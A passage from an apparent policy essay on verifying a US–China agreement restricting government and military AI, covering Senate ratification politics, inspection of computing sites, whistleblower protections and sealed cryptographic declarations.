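According to SIPRI, verification was mostly an American concern for two reasons. The Soviet Union published almost nothing about its forces, while the United States published more than anyone could read. Also, only a few Soviet leaders needed reassurance, whereas an American president had to persuade two-thirds of the Senate in a debate that included the press and rival agencies.

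According to the chapter, the need to win over the Senate was "considerably more important" than Soviet secrecy. American intelligence had found ways around the secrecy, as Colby confirmed, but doubtful senators still had to be persuaded. In the SALT II hearings, several of them argued that the loss of American listening posts in Iran would make parts of the treaty impossible to verify.

If this is right, open states may refuse equal declarations because of how they make decisions, even when they know enough about the other side. No legislature has yet voted on an agreement to declare government AI. A general opinion poll on AI treaties would be a poor substitute for such a vote, because 67 US senators would have to approve a particular text. Senators' past votes give some idea of how they behave.

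| Treaty | How others could check compliance | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1974 | No inspectors | 90–0 |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Exchange of data and on-site inspections | 93–5 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1990 | On-site measurement of larger tests | 98–0 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | International inspectors | 74–26, with 28 conditions |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | Worldwide sensors and on-site inspections | 48–51, rejected |
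| New START, 2010 | Exchange of data and on-site inspections | 71–26 |

The biological weapons ban, the treaty with the weakest checks, passed unanimously, while one with a worldwide network of sensors failed. The US arms control agency explained in 1976 that it had accepted the ban because it thought the weapons had little military value, though it admitted that violations were hard to detect, "particularly in countries with relatively closed societies". So the United States once knowingly accepted the kind of unequal bargain that Dodge and Hochberg oppose. Critics can fairly add that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty at the time.

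### What counts as adequate verification

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who has studied why the standard for verification changes, distinguishes three levels that American officials have demanded (*Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, 2019). Early in the Cold War, many wanted "foolproof" verification. Supporters of the 1970s treaties asked for "adequate" verification, which would deter militarily important violations or reveal them in time to prevent harm. The Reagan administration required "effective" verification, which in practice was close to the foolproof standard.

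The official definition of "effective" was less strict than that. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for Reagan, said the United States must be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added that it should detect patterns of smaller violations, as New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* recounts. Even under this definition, somebody has to decide which violations are significant and how much time is enough.

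A seismologist can estimate how small an explosion a network will detect, but no instrument can determine how large a hidden explosion the country can tolerate. That depends on what one thinks the other side wants and what it could do with a successful violation, as the Stimson Center also notes. *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) reports that governments reached agreement when the important players at home and abroad wanted one and thought workable checks would not be too burdensome. Opponents of an agreement made the real difficulties worse to block it.

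The 1999 vote illustrates this. Senators debated whether other countries could test in secret and whether American warheads would stay reliable without tests. But some Republicans would have supported the same treaty from a Republican president, according to Gallagher, and others privately wanted the United States free to test again. Better sensors would not have won over either group. From 1982 to 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated the checks on two nuclear test treaties that both countries had observed since 1977. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) found in *The politics of verification* that these talks, by contrast, produced useful new procedures and changed attitudes to Soviet compliance, but also showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends.

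Gallagher's argument is weak in one respect, because it can make every doubt about verification look like a pretext, and a senator's objection may be correct whatever the motive behind it. People who distrusted the biological treaty were right about the Soviet Union, which did have a germ weapons program.

Daley applies her point to an agreement on large AI training runs. He asks how big a hidden run the other side must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. Engineers can estimate what a given system would catch, but governments have to choose the threshold. He expects some objections to expose real faults and others to be attempts to kill the agreement, disguised as engineering requirements. Opponents have the easier task because they can present any imaginable evasion as proof that nothing can be verified.

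He takes his example from the test ban debates. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible, but it required suitable rock, difficult construction and the containment of every other trace. Opponents of the ban assumed that a cheat would manage all of this, while supporters stressed how much could go wrong. For AI, the equivalent may be a training run split among many small sites, or a downloaded model that a few people adapt in secret. Adapting a model is much easier than digging a cavity, so sceptics of the example agreement would have a stronger technical case than opponents of the test ban did.

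In the earlier worked example, the declarations left a 15% suspicion of the closed state and a 7% suspicion of the open one. The formula doesn't set an acceptable level, so a senator has to judge whether 15% is low enough. Someone whose main fear is a secret program to attack power grids might reject the agreement even at 5%, while someone who compares 15% with the 20% suspicion before the declaration might accept it.

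After New START, Gallagher thought a treaty strict enough for the Senate would probably be unacceptable to other countries, and one they would accept would probably be too weak for the Senate. A president could try to avoid this problem by exchanging AI declarations as a political commitment, without a Senate vote, as the United States does with its biological forms. That would be easier for a declaration than for the ban on use, because a 1977 law restricts a president's power to limit arms without Congress. But the next president could stop filing declarations just as easily.

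## Terms that could narrow the gap

Better treaty checks would narrow the gap even if they were identical for every country. In the earlier worked example, checks that caught 60% of hidden programs in both countries, instead of 20%, would cut the remaining suspicion from 15% to 8% for the closed state and from 7% to 4% for the open one. The gap would shrink from about seven percentage points to four, because inspectors would do in both countries the work that the press does in only one.

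*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with several of the possible terms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop large AI training runs under a council led by the United States and China. It goes much further than the example ban on using AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and they accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. But either kind of treaty has to deal with secret programs.

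### Checks on computing sites

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre whether or not the country has a free press. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say states could start doing this immediately, using visits and security cameras to check that declared chips stay where they are. The IAEA already runs more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites.

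Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people. Security features inside a chip could log its work. Separate devices could copy a sample of the data passing between chips. Sensors could measure power use, while inspectors rerun random pieces of the declared work elsewhere to check whether the results match and whether the declared work accounts for the measured power use. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The paper treats satellite images and open sources only as supplements, because a careful violator could evade them.

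The technical layers would add most in a closed state, where inspectors have less other evidence, but they suit activities that use thousands of chips for months. The draft treaty would cover much smaller clusters, forbidding any more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. The Chinese military laboratory that advertised for 16 H100s in 2025 would have stayed just within that limit. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

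The example ban also covers how existing models are used. According to Scher and colleagues, it is much harder to verify that nobody is doing something dangerous with an existing model than that nobody is training a new one. To catch a team designing a cyberattack, inspectors might have to read its prompts and the model's answers, which few intelligence services would allow.

Both sides would also worry about the equipment. China would have reason to distrust an American-designed chip that reports on its own work, and a power sensor could contain a hidden transmitter. The two governments could vet the designs together and take random samples apart. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that people will probably still be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified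 Intel security device. For the next few years, checking computing sites will therefore mostly require admitting human inspectors.

### Managed access to military sites

Article VII of the draft treaty allows sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners. Scher and colleagues expect that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and they admit that different rules for different sites could make the agreement look unfair. Nearly every important site for government-internal AI would qualify as sensitive.

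The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for managed access already let a host remove papers, cover equipment, log off its computers, and limit inspectors to some rooms that they choose at random. With the computers logged off, inspectors can still take samples at a chemical plant, but at a data centre they would see racks of machines without being able to tell what the machines had been running.

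The convention obliges a host that withholds access to make every reasonable effort to show compliance in some other way. For AI, this might be what *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that the inspectors supply and operate inside a room the host controls. The host would load its records or its model, the inspectors would run agreed tests, and the host would check everything that left the room. The result could be just a yes or no. Nobody has yet built a cluster that two rival governments both trust. The host might also load a tamer model than the one its operators use, and Scher and Thiergart list among the main difficulties making sure that inspectors test the right model.

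Inspectors also need a way to visit sites that a state has not declared. Article X of the draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the governing council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Unless negotiators changed the rule, either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. The chemical weapons treaty is stricter because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it within 12 hours. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under that treaty.

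Challenge inspections that the inspected country can't veto could raise detection more in China than in the United States, because fewer people in China could expose an undeclared site by other means. The United States might want a veto too, since its law on chemical weapons lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

### Interviews on neutral ground

Under Article IX of the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview each other's AI researchers. The home government might send someone to watch for misconduct. In a closed state, the observer's presence could keep the researcher from talking.

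Interviews in a third country, without an observer, would remove part of this pressure. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. By 7 March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews inside Iraq, and ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Council that interviews abroad might be freer from undue influence and that he would soon request some, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

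Private interviews abroad should help more with a closed state than with an open one. An American engineer who wants to report a hidden program can go to an inspector general or a congressional committee, or risk calling a reporter, but a Chinese engineer has no comparable choice. But the Chinese engineer may have parents or friends at home whom the government can punish, and the government could also coach its witnesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates the effectiveness of interviews as unclear because it depends on how well people can lie.

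The United States would have its own reasons to refuse interviews. A Pentagon cyber specialist interviewed by Chinese officials in Geneva might give away a secret or become a target for recruitment. The parties could limit the interviews to agreed questions and hire citizens of third countries to ask them. But the inspectors would still need to know whom to interview, and neither country is likely to hand over a full staff list for a secret laboratory.

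### Whistleblowers and asylum

Article X of the draft treaty would protect people who report violations, including employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, as well as their families. Governments could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them for reporting, and any secrecy agreement that forbade such a report would be void. Other parties to the treaty would offer them asylum and safe travel documents.

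A closed state could ignore the ban on retaliation, and no domestic court would stop it. An offer of asylum would be harder to block, provided the whistleblower can leave the country. The United States has made similar offers. A 1949 law allowed the CIA to bring in up to a hundred people a year, and a 1992 law set aside up to 750 visas for former Soviet scientists. Negotiators could also offer money. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests copying the US financial regulator's program, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government might see this as paying its citizens to betray it.

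Many employees would not know they had anything to report, because someone may work on a secret model for years without seeing the declaration that leaves it out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes letting staff read some of their employer's claims in confidence and meet the verifying side regularly in person. This would probably raise the chance of detection more in a closed state than in an open one, but it requires the closed state's cooperation.

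A more serious problem is that the draft requires its technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities but also to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A report about a secret Chinese project would therefore reach Beijing, and even with the name removed, the details might identify the whistleblower among a dozen people. A report from inside the NSA would also reach Beijing, which many US senators would regard as espionage authorized by treaty. Negotiators could let the body withhold a report from the accused government until the whistleblower was safe, but this would not satisfy the senators.

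Whistleblowing works best on projects with large staffs. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its 2023 model GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for the first Gemini. Adapting a downloaded model for a cyber unit might take only a handful of people, and even fewer as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

### How much researchers expect from insiders and spies

Researchers disagree about how far to trust these methods. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that whistleblower programs and interviews were "likely to be effective". A year later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rated the same methods, along with national intelligence, as having "unclear effectiveness". It still recommended them, partly because governments could introduce them quickly and people may also notice attempts to tamper with technical checks. Intelligence may also work without the host's cooperation.

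Scher and colleagues think that a determined intelligence service would most likely notice a large secret effort but could miss a few researchers with ordinary hardware. In 2026 *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* called secret data centres the most difficult problem and said that whistleblowers and intelligence would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Even these methods may find few of them. The paper reports that researchers used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models, and it identifies no way to find all clusters of that size. It concludes that it is uncertain how easily countries could verify such restrictions.

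These are expert judgments, and nobody has tested them on a real secret project. Three of the four works come from MIRI and share an author, Aaron Scher. The fourth, mostly by researchers at the RAND Corporation, draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. None of the four estimates how much less likely an insider is to come forward in China than in the United States.

Cameras and power meters can work equally well in both countries, but they do little to find undeclared sites, which is the hardest part of verification. For that, the researchers rely mainly on insiders and spies. This kind of evidence is the most unequal because closed states are better at silencing insiders and catching spies.

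### Satellites and public records

Spying from a distance is easier to protect by treaty. Article X of the draft forbids states to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them, a rule taken from the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The definition of these means covers satellites, signals interception and "cyber" collection, so a state that blocked an intruder from its data centre's network might be accused of interfering with verification. The draft protects only collection that is consistent with international law, but governments disagree about what the law says on cyber espionage.

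The definition does not mention public records, so China could close its company databases to foreigners, as it has begun to do, without breaking the rule.

Negotiators could extend the declarations, and missile testing offers a partial precedent. Missiles under test send measurements to the ground by radio, and the United States and the Soviet Union listened to each other's signals. The Soviet Union began to encrypt some of its own. The 1991 START treaty largely banned this encryption and required both countries to hand over recordings of nearly all the data, along with any equipment needed to play them. Each government agreed to give the other information that it previously had to intercept.

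An AI agreement could name certain public sources, such as military purchasing sites, company registers and court judgments, and forbid the parties from blocking foreign readers. Anyone abroad could check compliance by trying to open the sites. This should help detect violations more in China than in the United States, because analysts studying the United States have many other sources. Beijing would probably see the rule as foreign control over its own records, and Washington might dislike having to keep its contract data open to Chinese intelligence.

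The clause would also be easy to get around. An army could keep its purchasing site online and invite favoured companies by telephone. Many links to Chinese government documents stop working for ordinary technical reasons, and these failures would cause disputes too.

### More inspection in some states than others

The most direct remedy for the gap is to inspect closed states more heavily. The IAEA already varies its inspections by country, though not because of a country's press or politics.

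The International Atomic Energy Agency used to apply much the same inspection rules to every plant of a given type, so much of its effort went to countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as Canada, Germany and Japan. Iraq, with few declared facilities, received little. Under its later state-level approach, the agency looks at a country as a whole, works out how it could obtain material for a bomb, and concentrates on the most plausible ways. It considers, among other things, the country's nuclear technology, the quality of its accounting and its record of cooperation. A country where the agency has found no sign of diverted or undeclared material may receive fewer routine inspections, but it has the same legal duties as other countries with the same type of agreement.

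An AI agency could likewise send more inspectors where it had less other evidence, as the worked example would require for equal suspicion.

Russia led the criticism of the state-level approach from 2012. Its diplomats objected that the agency had gone ahead with it without proper approval from member states. They also argued that the agency's judgments could be subjective and political, and that intelligence from hostile governments might influence them. The agency kept the approach and published longer explanations in 2013 and 2014, insisting that its factors were objective.

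Russia's complaint would be stronger for AI. Nuclear inspectors can start from measured quantities of uranium and plutonium, but an AI agency would rely much more on judgment. If it counted the lack of a free press against a country, it would be grading political systems, and China would have good reason to call the terms unequal. The agency could instead use technical factors, such as how many chips a state could not account for or how often its past entries had proved wrong. But the United States might then receive more inspectors than China, because it has more chips and probably more programs. Uniform inspection is also biased, as Canada and Japan found, so the critics cannot simply treat it as neutral.

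### Sealed declarations

A closed state may refuse to declare its sites because the list would help an enemy choose targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a way around this for North Korea's nuclear program. North Korea would commit itself to a complete list at the start but reveal it one piece at a time. The same method could be applied to data centres.

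1. The state writes a record for each site, giving its location, purpose and contents.
2. It adds two random numbers to each record. It keeps the first secret, so that a rival cannot guess the contents and test the guess. The other side supplies the second, which proves that the state finished the record after receiving that number.
3. It puts each record through a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. A change of one letter produces a completely different string. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find another text that gives the same one.
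4. It joins the strings in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one string is left. It publishes that string, which would fit on a slip of paper.
5. When the other side challenges an entry, the state reveals that record and the few neighbouring strings needed to recalculate the final one. If the result matches the published string, the record was on the original list. All the other records stay hidden.

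This proves that the state has not changed the entry since it published the string, but not that the entry is true, so inspectors still have to visit the site.

Suppose a sealed list has 100 entries, ten of them false. If inspectors open 20 at random and can recognize a false one when they visit, they have about a 90% chance of catching at least one. Opening entries cannot reveal a secret laboratory that the state left off the list.

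Philippe and colleagues deal with omissions by covering the map of North Korea with about 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, and giving each one a record, which is blank if North Korea declares nothing there. They expected only 100 to 200 real sites. If the United States suspected a particular place, it could give the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open that record. A blank record would lead to a special inspection. North Korea could not secretly add the site afterwards, but the United States would have to find the site before it could ask for the record.

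A sealed list needs outside evidence as much as an open one does. China would learn of many American sites to ask about from audits, lawsuits and leaks, while the United States would learn of fewer Chinese ones. Used alone, sealed lists could lead to more challenges against the open state. They also suit buildings better than models, because a model has no fixed location and a rival cannot ask for the record of a model it has never heard of.

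*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a more elaborate version that tracks each warhead through its life. Every move or repair adds a sealed record linked to the one before, with a short mathematical proof that the change obeyed the treaty's rules. The system combines American and Russian hash functions and stays secure as long as either function does. Its developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

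Perry and Zhukov rely on the two countries' existing warhead databases and argue that both governments have strong reasons to keep them accurate, because with false records they might lose track of a bomb. AI records are much less reliable, and the Pentagon's count of its AI uses is probably too low. If the United States sealed a list based on that count, it might commit itself to an error that China could later prove.

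Closed states have the most to gain from sealing, since they could sign without first giving up a target list. They might still fear pressure to unseal their whole declaration in a crisis. An American senator might object that the sealed string reveals nothing, so the agreement would offer little reassurance until inspections began.

### Declaring less

States could also agree to report incidents instead of listing their models. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon. Neither had to say how many weapons it owned. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could work similarly if it covered military systems.

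A duty to report incidents would apply more equally than most other terms when the damage crosses a border. If a Chinese military AI agent broke into an Australian database, Australia could discover the intrusion without relying on Chinese press reports. But it would still have to trace the attack, and it would learn nothing about an accident inside a sealed Chinese network. No government would report an attack it had ordered, either.

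The other possibility is to exchange rules of use, such as which decisions require human approval and which targets are forbidden. Neither country would give up much, since China says it prefers openness about intentions to openness about capabilities, and the United States already publishes its policy on autonomous weapons. But exchanging rules would not make a hidden program easier to find, and Dodge and Hochberg's objection that only the Americans would have to follow the rules would apply again.

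Scher and colleagues would begin with modest steps like these because arms control agreements have usually grown in stages. The biological weapons forms also began as a modest step, but the parties have barely changed them since 1991.
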